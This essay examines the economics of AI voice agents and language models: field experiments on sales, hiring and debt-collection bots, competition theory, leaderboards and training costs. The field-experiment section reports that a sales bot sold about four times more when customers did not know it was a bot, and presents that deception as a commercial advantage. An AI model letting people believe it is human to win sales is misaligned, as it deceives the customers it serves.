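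OpenAI's recent results suggest that a disappointing model can slow revenue growth. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months and was 20% below what it had hoped for. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. People familiar with the company blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and said customers had not increased their spending. If they are right, even a company of OpenAI's size needs visible improvements to keep growing. But two months is a short period, and customers could also have held back because of price or because they preferred Anthropic.

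### What voice agents earn and save in experiments

Sales figures reflect what buyers expect from a product. Researchers can test whether it meets those expectations by running field experiments, in which they randomly assign real customers to a machine or a person and compare the results.

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Some customers spoke to a human worker and others to a bot that followed a highly structured script. The researchers varied whether and when the bot identified itself as a bot. When it didn't, the bot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt and thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

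Disclosure changed what customers believed but not what the bot could do, so the fall in sales measures how much the company gained from letting them think they were talking to a person. It gained about four out of five sales this way. But the task was easy, because the bot was offering an attractive loan renewal and customers responded within a minute, so it only had to pass for a person briefly. Disclosure also reduced sales less among people who had used AI before, and many more people have used it since 2019. Where the law requires a bot to identify itself at the start, the seller loses much of this advantage.

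*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports the most direct test of human-likeness, in which a Chinese freight platform used a voice bot to call 11,000 truck drivers about jobs. In some calls the bot used interjections and filler words, which raised the chance of a response by more than 5.6%, the length of conversations by 24.9% and the chance that a driver intended to accept the order by 10.1%. Telling drivers at the start that they were talking to a bot reduced the chance of a response by about 11%, but the fillers still helped after this disclosure, so their advantage did not depend entirely on deception. Drivers also disclosed more to the bot when it used fillers, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater trust.

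A much larger experiment found benefits from a voice agent that immediately said it was an AI. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants assigned to the agent received an offer 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a person. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

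Applicants rated the agent's interviews as less natural than those with human recruiters but otherwise similar. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the agent. Convenience probably explains much of this, because the agent was available at any hour, including straight after the invitation. However, about 5% of its interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They link the better results to the agent interviewing applicants more consistently than a group of human recruiters does.

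The researchers also estimated the savings. At ElevenLabs' price of $0.08 a minute, an interview of median length (9.6 minutes) would cost $0.77, which they raised to $1.30 to allow for other expenses. They assumed that a human interview cost $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one. In a low-wage country, the agent would therefore save $1.18 per interview and repay an assumed set-up cost of $10,000 after 8,475 interviews. In a high-wage country, it would take 1,972. With the most expensive agent they considered, at $3.03 an interview, a company in a low-wage country would never recover the set-up cost.

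These savings shrink when the agent is unreliable. If 5% of its interviews crash and a person has to repeat them, the average cost per interview rises by 12 cents, about a tenth of the saving in the cheapest case. The estimate doesn't include the time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they did not conduct. That time could matter, since the median wait between interview and decision was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one.

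Voice agents have also done worse than people. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on calls to borrowers who were late in repaying a Chinese consumer lender. AI callers handled half of the cases for the first five days of lateness, and human callers handled the other half. By the fifth day, the AI callers had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money. People then took over all the cases, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed further over the next 11 months. After accounting for wages, the AI callers were as cost-effective as people on small debts and less cost-effective on larger ones.

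Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on AI callers within the first ten seconds than on human callers. But conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. The researchers suspect that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, so a more realistic voice might not fix this. The technology was also much weaker than today's, since the lender's biggest improvement came in 2021, well before the current generation of voice agents.

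That improvement provides rare evidence of what a better model is worth to the same buyer. The lender ran old and new versions at the same time and randomly assigned cases between them. The upgrades mainly improved speech recognition and understanding, and the most successful one added three percentage points to the money recovered by day five. Human callers, left with fewer easy cases, then collected about three points less on day six. The total was therefore similar, and the lender gained by having the machine do more of the work.

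### How much of the spending is for realism

Buyers have good reasons to pay for better agents even if they care little about realism. Deutsche Telekom is both a customer of ElevenLabs and an investor in it, and an executive at its investment arm listed "quality, latency and security" as what voice products need. ElevenLabs promotes expressiveness, short delays and reliability, and sends engineers to adapt agents for particular customers. Any of these could explain why its ARR doubled, as could improvements in the language models behind its agents. It isn't possible to tell from the company's figures how much each contributed.

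Some of the qualities buyers pay for also add realism. People usually answer each other quickly, so a long silence both wastes a caller's time and makes the speaker seem like a machine. A company that pays for faster responses also gets a more realistic conversation. Reliability is different, because processing a refund correctly doesn't make an agent sound more human. Price can work against realism, since a buyer choosing between two acceptable voices may well take the cheaper one.

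*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five field experiments with 123,946 outbound calls, in which no voice was best for everyone. Gentle and stern tones persuaded more people than a flirtatious one, and the apparent age of the voice made no overall difference. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the city and whether it was a weekend. A company making such calls may benefit more from choosing among many voices than from using one that sounds slightly more human.

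Greater general capability doesn't guarantee more sales either. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compared two website sales agents, one trained on commercial conversations and one based on a frontier model, in a randomised trial with 14.8 million visitors. The specialised agent increased revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with having no agent and by 16.9% compared with the frontier agent. These estimates imply that the frontier agent reduced revenue per visitor by about 6%, although the margins of error are wide enough that it may have had no effect. The specialised agent converted the visitors it talked to at about the same rate as human sellers did. A retailer with these results would pay to train its agent in sales before it paid for a more capable general model.

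The freight experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest to isolating the value of sounding human, which varies widely between buyers because it depends on how much each successful call is worth. As a rough example, suppose that 100 calls normally produce ten accepted orders, each worth $5 to the platform. A 10% increase adds one order, or five cents per call. If each success were instead a loan worth $200 to a lender, the same increase would be worth $2 per call. Buyers with a lot at stake in each conversation therefore have the strongest reason to pay for a bot that sounds human. But the platform achieved its gain by adding a few words and sounds to what the bot said, which a buyer can often do without paying for a better voice model.

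## Why rival developers keep investing in quality

Customers who pay more for a better voice give sellers a reason to build one. But a seller with loyal customers could leave its product as it is and keep the money. According to the second premise, rivals make this too risky, because customers will move to a company that has spent more on its models. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether competition has this effect.

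### Theories of competition and innovation

In 1962, Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has a weak incentive to innovate because a new product replaces profits it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose the only seller of synthetic voices makes $10 million a year, and a better voice would raise this to $12 million. The improvement is worth $2 million a year to that seller. A newcomer with the same voice might make $7 million a year in competition with the old one, and all of it would be a gain because the newcomer has no existing profit to lose.

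The monopolist has a much stronger incentive if it expects a newcomer. Suppose a newcomer with the better voice would cut the monopolist's profit to $3 million. If the monopolist developed the voice first, it would make $12 million, a difference of $9 million. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery set out this argument in 1982, and it implies that even a dominant company will invest if the threat of entry is credible.

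In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter argued that large companies drove much of economic progress, because they had the profits to pay for research and enough market power to keep some of the reward. If rivals can immediately copy a better product and sell it at cost, its developer can't recover the money spent on it.

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) combined the two views by asking how close the rivals are. Suppose two equally good sellers make $4 million each, and either would make $10 million if it moved ahead, so moving ahead is worth $6 million. If fiercer competition cuts the profit of equal sellers to $1 million but leaves the leader's at $10 million, moving ahead becomes worth $9 million, and both have more reason to innovate. A seller that has fallen behind and earns nothing has less reason to innovate, because the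 value of catching up falls from $4 million to $1 million.

Aghion and colleagues predict that innovation first rises with competition and then falls, forming an inverted U. Rivals tend to stay level when competition is mild, and more competition pushes them to innovate to get ahead. Intense competition leaves more industries with a leader and several followers that have little to gain from catching up. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in data on British companies from 1973 to 1994, using patents to measure innovation and profit margins to measure competition. In 2013, however, Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship in American data, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

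John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) argues that rivals spend more on research and advertising as their market grows, because each improvement in a product's appeal reaches more customers. Companies pay these costs once and can't recover them, and the rising expense limits how many companies can survive. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries and found that large markets supported many small producers of plain goods such as salt, but that a few companies continued to dominate the markets for heavily advertised products.

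Training a model is a cost of this kind, since the developer pays it once and can then serve any number of customers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier language model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Sutton's theory therefore suggests that spending on such models will keep rising as the market grows, but that few companies will be able to afford it.

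### A contest between two developers

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) treats AI development as a contest in which each developer's benefit depends on how good its model is relative to the others. Each developer decides how much to invest in capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Its payoff is its average chance of beating a rival in a direct comparison, with more weight on the more important capabilities, minus the cost of its investment.

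The simplest case has two equal developers and one capability. Suppose that a developer that invests *x* gets a model of quality ln(1 + *x*), so each further unit of investment adds less than the last, and that each unit costs *k*. Suppose also that the quality gap determines the chance of winning through the logistic curve, which is the curve behind Elo scores. If the rival invests *y*, the developer's payoff is:

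(1 + x) / (2 + x + y) − kx

The fraction is its chance of winning. An extra unit of investment raises that chance by (1 + *y*) / (2 + *x* + *y*)², and the developer should keep investing until this gain equals *k*. The two developers face the same problem, so they invest the same amount. Setting *y* equal to *x* reduces the condition to 1 / [4(1 + *x*)] = *k*, which gives:

x = 1/(4k) − 1

| Cost per unit (*k*) | Investment (*x*) | Quality | Chance of winning | Payoff |
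|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 1.61 | 50% | 0.300 |
| 0.025 | 9 | 2.30 | 50% | 0.275 |

When the cost halves, investment more than doubles and quality rises by 43%, yet each developer still wins half the time. Both end up slightly worse off because each spends 0.225 instead of 0.20. If neither invested, each would have a higher payoff of 0.50. But at the original cost, a developer that stopped investing while its rival continued to invest 4 would win only one comparison in six, and its payoff would fall from 0.30 to 0.17. Customers benefit from the better models.

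The same formula shows Sutton's effect. If winning is worth *V* instead of 1, each developer's best investment becomes *V*/(4*k*) − 1. With *k* at 0.05, doubling *V* from 1 to 2 raises that investment from 4 to 9 and each developer's spending from 0.20 to 0.45. A growing market therefore leads to better models even if neither developer pulls ahead.

Developers invest less when they are unevenly matched than each would against an equal. If one developer pays 0.025 per unit and the other 0.05, the first invests 7.9 and wins two-thirds of comparisons, while the second invests 3.4. Both hold back because a small improvement changes the result most when the two are level. If a developer's chance of winning is *P*, the effect of a little extra quality is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Aghion and colleagues similarly argue that close rivals have the most reason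 to innovate. Leaderboards can help show whether real developers are close rivals.

### Evidence from language models

Raman and colleagues analysed the ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's rating advantage shrank by 53% over the tenth-ranked model, 61% over the 20th and 66% over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times, so the narrowing did not come only from a few companies releasing many models.

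Developers also improved most where they were weakest. In a category such as coding, a developer's next models gained an average of 4.8 extra points for every ten points it trailed the leader. The pattern appeared in 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. These developers did not give up when they fell far behind, though the theory of the inverted U allows for that. Some of the effect could come from chance, because an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one. The researchers tested for this and concluded that it could not explain the whole pattern. Their data still can't prove that competition caused the improvement, since cheaper computing and shared research would also help developers catch up.

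Zhang and colleagues show the effect on revenue more clearly. They followed sales of individual model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch to another company's model by changing one line of text. A version's trained parameters don't wear out, so any loss of sales must come from changes around it. The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, and rivals' price cuts explained almost none of the loss.

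As the second premise requires, a developer that keeps its profits and stops improving will lose most of its market share within months, at least among customers who can easily leave. Zhang and colleagues estimate that between three-quarters and six-sevenths of investment in new versions only replaces value that older versions have lost. But the market was growing so quickly that a typical version still on sale after a year earned almost as much revenue as before. A developer could therefore stop improving for a while without its income falling, although it would miss nearly all of the market's growth.

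OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most. The data leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts, which may take longer to change models. How fast a model loses share also depends on what it is used for. A frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, and did not decline in translation. Of these uses, role-play is the closest to the conversation that companion apps sell. Its slower decline suggests that customers who want a particular character or manner have less reason to switch whenever a more capable model appears.

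By late November 2026, the leading developers' language models were very close in ordinary conversation, though one developer could still be well ahead in harder work. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the weekly ranking by the site now called Arena, gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the top score of 1,527 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in fifth place, 1,506. A gap of 21 points means that people would prefer the leader in about 53% of comparisons. Three new models entered the top 20 that week. Claude Fable 5.2 was only seventh on this general list, but it clearly led Arena's separate ranking for agents, which carry out tasks.

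### Changes of leader in synthetic speech

First place has also changed often in synthetic speech. Artificial Analysis calculates scores separately for its provider-voice board, where sellers use their own voices, and its controlled-voice board, where all models clone the same voices, so scores from the two aren't comparable. The specialist Inworld already held first place in November 2025, according to its partner Modular (2025). Some of the 2026 dates for the provider-voice board come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard and its *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026), and others come from copies of the scores in Magic Hour (2026) and in Oliff's *Best TTS APIs 2026*, an article for the voice company Speechify.

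| Date in 2026 | First on the provider-voice board | Developer | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | TTS 1.5 Max | Inworld | 1,217 | Magic Hour |
| 3 June | Fun-Realtime-TTS | Alibaba | 1,219 | Artificial Analysis |
| August | Simba 3.2 | Speechify | 1,229 | Artificial Analysis |
| 23 September | Sonic 3.6 (highest commercial model) | Cartesia | 1,273 | Oliff |

The September entry covers only commercial models, because Oliff left out one open-weight model from the top ten, and that model could have been first. Alibaba also led briefly in July. On 20 July, 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布语音合成大模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS，登顶Artificial Analysis榜首* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus was first with a score of 1,237, but did not specify the board. A Speechify press release announced first place for Simba 3.2 later that summer, and by August the two models were two points apart on the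 provider-voice board. 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一* reported that Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS was first on the controlled-voice board by late September, with a score of 1,177.

The contest became much closer during the spring. In April, Inworld's model led the second-placed model, ElevenLabs' Eleven v3, by 40 points. By 3 June, 24 points separated the top five models, which came from developers including Alibaba, Google, Inworld and Cartesia. The spread among the top five language models in November was about the same.

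A developer can lose a leading position quickly, as Speechify did with Simba 3.2. According to Oliff, in *Artificial Analysis TTS leaderboard*, newer models had pushed it down to eighth or ninth by 13 October, even though its score had risen by 15 points since August. Speechify released a successor, Simba 3.5, eight days later.

ElevenLabs has been slower to respond to its place in the ranking. In August, Eleven v3 ranked tenth and cost ten times as much as the leader by Artificial Analysis' estimate. The company's annual recurring revenue still grew between May and September. Its customers may have cared more about its agents platform, its large choice of voices or its engineers' help, or they may have had contracts that made switching difficult. This growth despite a lower rank suggests that the penalty for falling behind is weaker in voice than Zhang and colleagues found for language models.

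Even so, ElevenLabs kept investing. On 28 September it released Eleven v4. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes the model's architecture as entirely new and reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it first and that listeners preferred it to competing models about 75% of the time. On the Elo scale, 75% would be a lead of roughly 190 points, more than three times the distance between first and tenth place in August. The company's own test therefore probably used different scripts or weaker rivals than the arena does. ElevenLabs put the ranking in the announcement's opening lines, which shows that it considers the ranking important. Speechify and Alibaba clearly agree, since they also advertise their positions.

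### Why specialists can lead on voice

OpenAI and Google have far more money than any specialist, yet specialists held seven of the top ten places on the board in August. OpenAI's highest-ranked model, TTS-1 HD, dated from November 2023 and was 26th, while its newer GPT-Realtime-2 was 43rd. Microsoft's best model was 22nd and Amazon's was 42nd.

In a second example from Raman and colleagues, two developers compete on two equally important capabilities, and each is four times as productive as its rival in one of them. With suitable costs, each invests only in its strength. It wins two-thirds of comparisons there and one-third in the other capability, so both win half overall. A company can therefore do less in an area because its researchers and computers are more useful elsewhere, even if it could afford to compete. For OpenAI, an improvement in coding may be worth more than a better voice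 for audiobooks. Raman and colleagues also found some lasting strengths in their data. Cohere, for example, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall level would suggest.

Money may also matter less for voice because a good voice model can be very small. Kokoro, a free model with 82 million parameters, scored 1,055 in August, seven points below GPT-Realtime-2. If a small team can train a competitive model, a frontier developer's much larger computing budget is less of an advantage. Low entry costs would also explain why the number of models on the provider-voice board grew from 71 in spring to 92 in August. Under Sutton's theory, small companies will struggle to keep up if greater spending starts to produce much better voices.

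GPT-Realtime-2's low rank in the Speech Arena is poor evidence of how well it holds a conversation. Listeners there judge short clips of prepared text read aloud, whereas the model is designed mainly for live conversation, which OpenAI has recently concentrated on.

However, specialists can't count on general-purpose developers staying away. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* that Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and a cheaper Flash-Lite version on 23 September, with more than 2,000 ready-made voices and up to 130 languages. On that day's provider-voice board, the better version was only 13 points behind Cartesia's leading model, and Alibaba was one point further back. Google and Alibaba can both use income from elsewhere to pay for voice research, so they pose the kind of credible threat to specialists that Gilbert and Newbery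 had in mind.

### Price cuts and free models

Close rivals can also compete by charging less. According to Artificial Analysis, the price of Inworld's Realtime TTS 1.5 Max fell from $35 per million characters in June to $26 in August, and VUI Labs' Luna TTS fell from $80 in August to $15 in September. But Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 rose from $39 to $49 over the summer, and Speechify charges twice as much for Simba 3.5 as for Simba 3.2. In Speechify's own blind tests, listeners preferred the new model in 63% of comparisons. So sellers don't always have to cut prices to keep customers, and some can still charge more for better quality.

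ElevenLabs appears to have cut its price when it launched v4, although the size of the cut is uncertain. Artificial Analysis put Eleven v3 at $100 per million characters in August, and v4 cost $80 in November. However, Artificial Analysis assumes that subscribers use only 80% of their allowance, which alone would turn a list price of $80 into $100. Oliff compared sellers' own prices on launch day and found that v3 cost about eight times as much as Simba 3.2, or roughly $80. At the least, ElevenLabs charged no more for the better model than for the old one.

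Open-weight models add to the pressure, because a customer can run one without paying its developer. In spring, the best open-weight model on the provider-voice board, Fish Audio S2 Pro, was 87 points behind the leader. By August it was 106 points behind, a gap at which listeners would prefer the leader about 65% of the time. MiniMax had released a paid model with a slightly higher score in October 2025, so S2 Pro was at least five months behind when Fish Audio released it in March 2026. A seller that stopped improving could therefore expect a free rival to match it in less than a year.

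The gap then narrowed sharply. The unnamed open-weight model in September's top ten must have scored at least 1,199, the score of the lowest commercial model on Oliff's list. That put it no more than 74 points behind Cartesia's model, which listeners would choose over it at most 61% of the time. At the end of the month, Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) described the pace of open releases as "incredible". Among language models, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29th on Arena's November list but only 45 points behind the leader, which people would choose over it about 56% of the time.

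Free models can push sellers to improve or discourage them from trying. Sellers can still charge for a voice that stays clearly better than the free ones. If free models match each improvement within weeks, developers will have little time to recover their costs, and Schumpeter's objection becomes much more serious. In early 2026, free voice models lagged far enough behind to leave developers some reward, but September's results suggest that the lag may be getting shorter.

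### When competition reduces investment

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) presents an economic model of two companies that fine-tune the same provider's AI, training it further on their own data, and sell the results to the public. If policies make the companies compete harder on price, they earn less from each sale and have less reason to pay for fine-tuning, so product quality can fall. These policies benefit customers overall only when computing or data preparation is expensive. In the economic model, customers always benefit from policies that make the companies compete harder on quality, for example by stopping them from exaggerating what their products can do.

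The result applies most directly to a voice company whose agents run on another developer's language model, and less directly to rivals that each train their own. Even among those rivals, it matters whether they compete on quality or price. Buyers can reward the better voice if they can hear and measure the difference, but otherwise they will tend to choose the cheaper one.

A larger number of rivals can have a similar effect. In Raman and colleagues' model, the number of equal rivals makes no difference to each developer's investment, because its payoff is an average chance of winning. But sellers earn money by winning customers, and each additional seller leaves fewer customers for the others. Suppose that each seller's share of customers is proportional to 1 + *x* and that its payoff is this share minus its costs. With *n* equal sellers, each invests:

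x = (n − 1) / (n²k) − 1

If *k* is 0.025, each seller invests 9 when there are two sellers, 5.4 when there are five and 2.6 when there are ten. The best available model is therefore worse with ten sellers than with two. If the market were almost three times as valuable, each of the ten sellers would also invest 9. Rapid growth in demand can thus hide the fact that more rivals discourage investment, which would become visible if growth slowed.

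*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) finds a similar condition in a model of AI and renewable energy. A developer chooses how capable to make its AI, and energy use rises with capability according to a power law. If the exponent is 2, doubling capability takes four times as much energy. The developer builds the most capable model it can when customers' willingness to pay grows with capability at least as fast as energy use does. Competition reduces developers' profit margins and makes them more sensitive to energy costs. They still build the most capable models if the market is large enough, but in a moderately sized market competition can lead them to build less capable ones.

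The size of the market therefore matters more to the second premise than the number of rivals. Voice companies had both rising demand and close competitors in 2026, conditions that favor investment. Frontier language models cost far more to train, so a revenue slowdown like OpenAI's in the autumn could affect their development sooner.

Acquisitions can weaken competition in another way. In Varadhan and colleagues' listening experiment, PlayHT had the highest human fooling rate of any system. Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in July 2025, and none of the 92 models on the provider-voice board in August 2026 were from PlayHT. A large company can also hire the people who built a rival. Alan Cowen, who founded the voice company Hume AI, was one of the two Google employees who announced Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS. Deutscher notes that Google tested the new models on a benchmark that Hume developed,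 where they came first and second. Hume's latest model, Octave 2, ranked 49th on the provider-voice board in August.

So far, new voice models have appeared faster than acquisitions have removed them. The chance of selling to a large company may encourage people to build more. An acquisition's effect depends largely on what the buyer does with the technology. If the buyer keeps selling the voice and gives the team more computing power, quality may improve faster. If it reserves the voice for its own products, other customers lose a supplier and the remaining sellers lose a competitor.

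*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that an acquisition joining a model developer to a company that uses models has mixed effects. The combined company no longer charges itself for access, so it has more reason to adapt the model well for its customers. But it is also committed to its own model, even when a rival's would be easier to adapt. Customers gain if the company learns a lot from using one model for a long time, and can lose if it learns little. The paper holds the quality of the underlying models fixed, so its results concern how well companies use a model, not how quickly developers improve it. A voice-agent company that now buys its language model from whichever supplier is best could lose that choice if it were sold to OpenAI or Google.

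## How money is turned into better models

Pressure from rivals leads to better models only if developers can improve their models by spending money. In the listening experiment by Varadhan and colleagues, the commercial systems fooled listeners about 20 points more often than the best open model, as the third premise would predict. But the experiment can't show whether the commercial developers had more recordings, larger models or more skilled researchers. These inputs have very different costs, and some run out sooner than others.

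### From recordings to a finished voice

Developers usually train a voice model in stages, with less but better material each time. *EmpDPO* (2026) reports the amounts used for a model that can stress chosen words. The researchers began with 300,000 hours of speech in 21 languages. They continued with 711 hours of high-quality speech, in which 45% of the samples had the stressed words marked. Finally, they used 5,171 pairs of clips that the model had generated, with a better and a worse version in each pair.

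The initial stage needs the most computing power, but it can be cheap. For *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained audio models with up to four billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using up to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations per model. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the largest run would take about 9,000 chip-hours and cost about $27,000. A commercial model may need far more computing power, and researchers make many trial runs for each model they release. Even so, the cost of entry is far below the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a frontier language model.

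Developers also pay for variety in the recordings. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) lists speech from 20 Chinese dialect regions, long narration, and examples of laughter, coughing, breathing and sighing. It also lists rare characters and mathematical formulas. Breathing and laughter can make a voice sound more human, but formulas only make it more accurate, so not all of a larger data budget goes towards realism.

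In the last stage of training, many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language-model research. The model receives pairs of clips and learns to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The Qwen Team built such pairs from human feedback. *EmpDPO* chose its pairs with software that checked for transcription errors, predicted listeners' quality ratings and measured how closely the voice matched the original. Software costs much less than listeners, but the pairs it selects can reflect only the qualities it measures.

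Better examples don't guarantee a better model. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained an existing model, CosyVoice, to prefer recordings of real people to its own speech. Before training, speech recognition software got 3.87% of the model's words wrong. Training with one method, direct preference optimization (DPO), increased the error rate to 4.59% at one setting and to 29.78% at another. With two related methods, the error rate was between 3.67% and 3.77%.

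DPO rewards a model for widening the gap in probability between a good clip and a bad one, so the model can succeed by making both less probable, as long as the bad one falls further. Vu and colleagues found that every human recording they checked became less probable under DPO, though they don't claim that this caused the errors. Their small improvements could be chance, but an error rate of nearly 30% is too large to dismiss as chance. A company that paid for the same recordings could end up with a better voice or a much worse one, depending on which method its researchers chose.

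Products already in use can supply more training data, and *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026) describes ElevenLabs' plan to make more use of it. In the coming months, businesses will be able to fine-tune ElevenLabs' voice models on their own call data to improve whatever each chooses, such as customer satisfaction or reliability. The models will therefore become more realistic only where realism improves the chosen measure, and some of the gains may stay with the business that supplied the data.

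### What voice models inherit from language models

Because voice models are built much like chatbots, their developers can also borrow training methods that language-model companies have already paid for. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using one such method, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training favours those that score well. The developers also used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to grade how well the speech followed instructions, a job that would otherwise require paid listeners.

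Practically all recent models that learn to converse from millions of hours of speech also rely on text, either by starting from a text model or by including text in their training, according to *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (2025). Speech is an inefficient way to learn language, because most of the signal describes how something sounds. In *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026) estimate that the words in a second of conversation amount to about four text tokens, but their model needs 80 frames to represent that second. Earlier research found that speech-only models improved about a thousand times more slowly than text models as computing increased. Ramapuram and colleagues caution that this may be an overestimate, because the earlier researchers didn't adjust their training settings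 for each model size.

Researchers tested how far a speech model could get without learning from text. Their largest model, developed at Apple, had 16 billion parameters and trained on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It produced emotional speech in several languages and with several speakers but could not stay coherent for long. The researchers concluded that making such models larger was impractical unless someone found a better way to represent speech or added text.

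Voice developers may not need a finished language model to benefit from text. Manakul and colleagues found that training from scratch on a mixture of speech and text was more stable and gave better results than starting from a text model. With 5% text in the mixture, the model learned much more about language without getting worse at audio, but larger shares of text did make it worse at audio. The Qwen Team's experience was different, but they wanted a voice that follows written instructions, while Manakul and colleagues wanted one model for many audio and text tasks.

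### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how much a model will improve with size and training data. Researchers usually measure improvement by the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. A common form of the law is:

L = L₀ + A/n^α + B/d^β

Here *L* is the loss, *n* is the number of parameters, *d* is the number of training tokens, and *L₀* is the loss that would remain however large *n* and *d* became. If α is 0.3, doubling the size of the model reduces the part of the error due to size by 19%. The next doubling reduces what remains of that part by 19%, so each doubling costs more and reduces the loss by less.

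Manakul and colleagues fitted a scaling law for audio by training 64 models at seven computing budgets. They found that the best use of ten times as much computing is to make the model 2.3 times larger and the training data 3.8 times larger, whereas for text both should become about 3.2 times larger. As computing budgets grow, audio developers therefore need to expand their training data faster than text developers do. Models with a lower loss also produced clearer speech and copied voices more closely, but these gains slowed at the largest budget.

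The sound of a voice may stop improving long before its language does. Ramapuram and colleagues used software to predict how listeners would rate their models' audio. The predicted ratings reached the range of real recordings with little computing and then levelled off, but the models' sequences of speech sounds kept becoming more like those of real language. The predictions correlate poorly with human ratings, so they don't prove that the voices sounded human. Still, the results suggest that a developer would gain more from using extra computing to improve what a voice says than to improve its audio quality.

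The Apple model generates speech by gradually removing noise, and its audio quality depended more on how the researchers varied the noise during training than on the amount of training. Better designs can even get below the floor in a scaling law. The researchers estimated a floor of 0.0055 for their original design, but the 16-billion-parameter model, which also used features from a speech recognition system, reached 0.0047. A scaling law can therefore predict the return from spending more on an existing design, but not from paying someone to invent a new one.

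### How much a profit-seeking developer would spend

Investment can remain profitable despite diminishing returns if customers pay enough for small improvements. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) combines scaling laws with customer demand to work out how much a developer should spend on training. The developer in their analysis sells a language model's output by the token and chooses the model's size *n*, the amount of training data *d* and the number of tokens to sell *t*.

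The price depends on the model's quality *q* and on how much the developer sells:

p = ωf(q) − δt

The term ω*f*(*q*) is the highest price at which anyone would buy a token. The developer has to lower the price by δ for each additional token it wants to sell. The function *f* comes from customers' reservation qualities. Hao and Merrill assume that the number of customers with a minimum near *q* is proportional to 1/*q*^(1+γ), which gives:

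f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

If γ is zero, *f*(*q*) is ln *q*. The value of γ determines how quickly customers lose interest in further improvement, as the table shows.

| γ | Rise in *f* when quality goes from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.77 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 2.66 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

At −1, each extra unit of quality raises the price by the same amount. At zero, each doubling of quality raises it by the same amount, so an extra unit adds half as much once quality has doubled.

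Quality depends on whichever is scarcer, model size or data:

q = min(an^α, bd^β)

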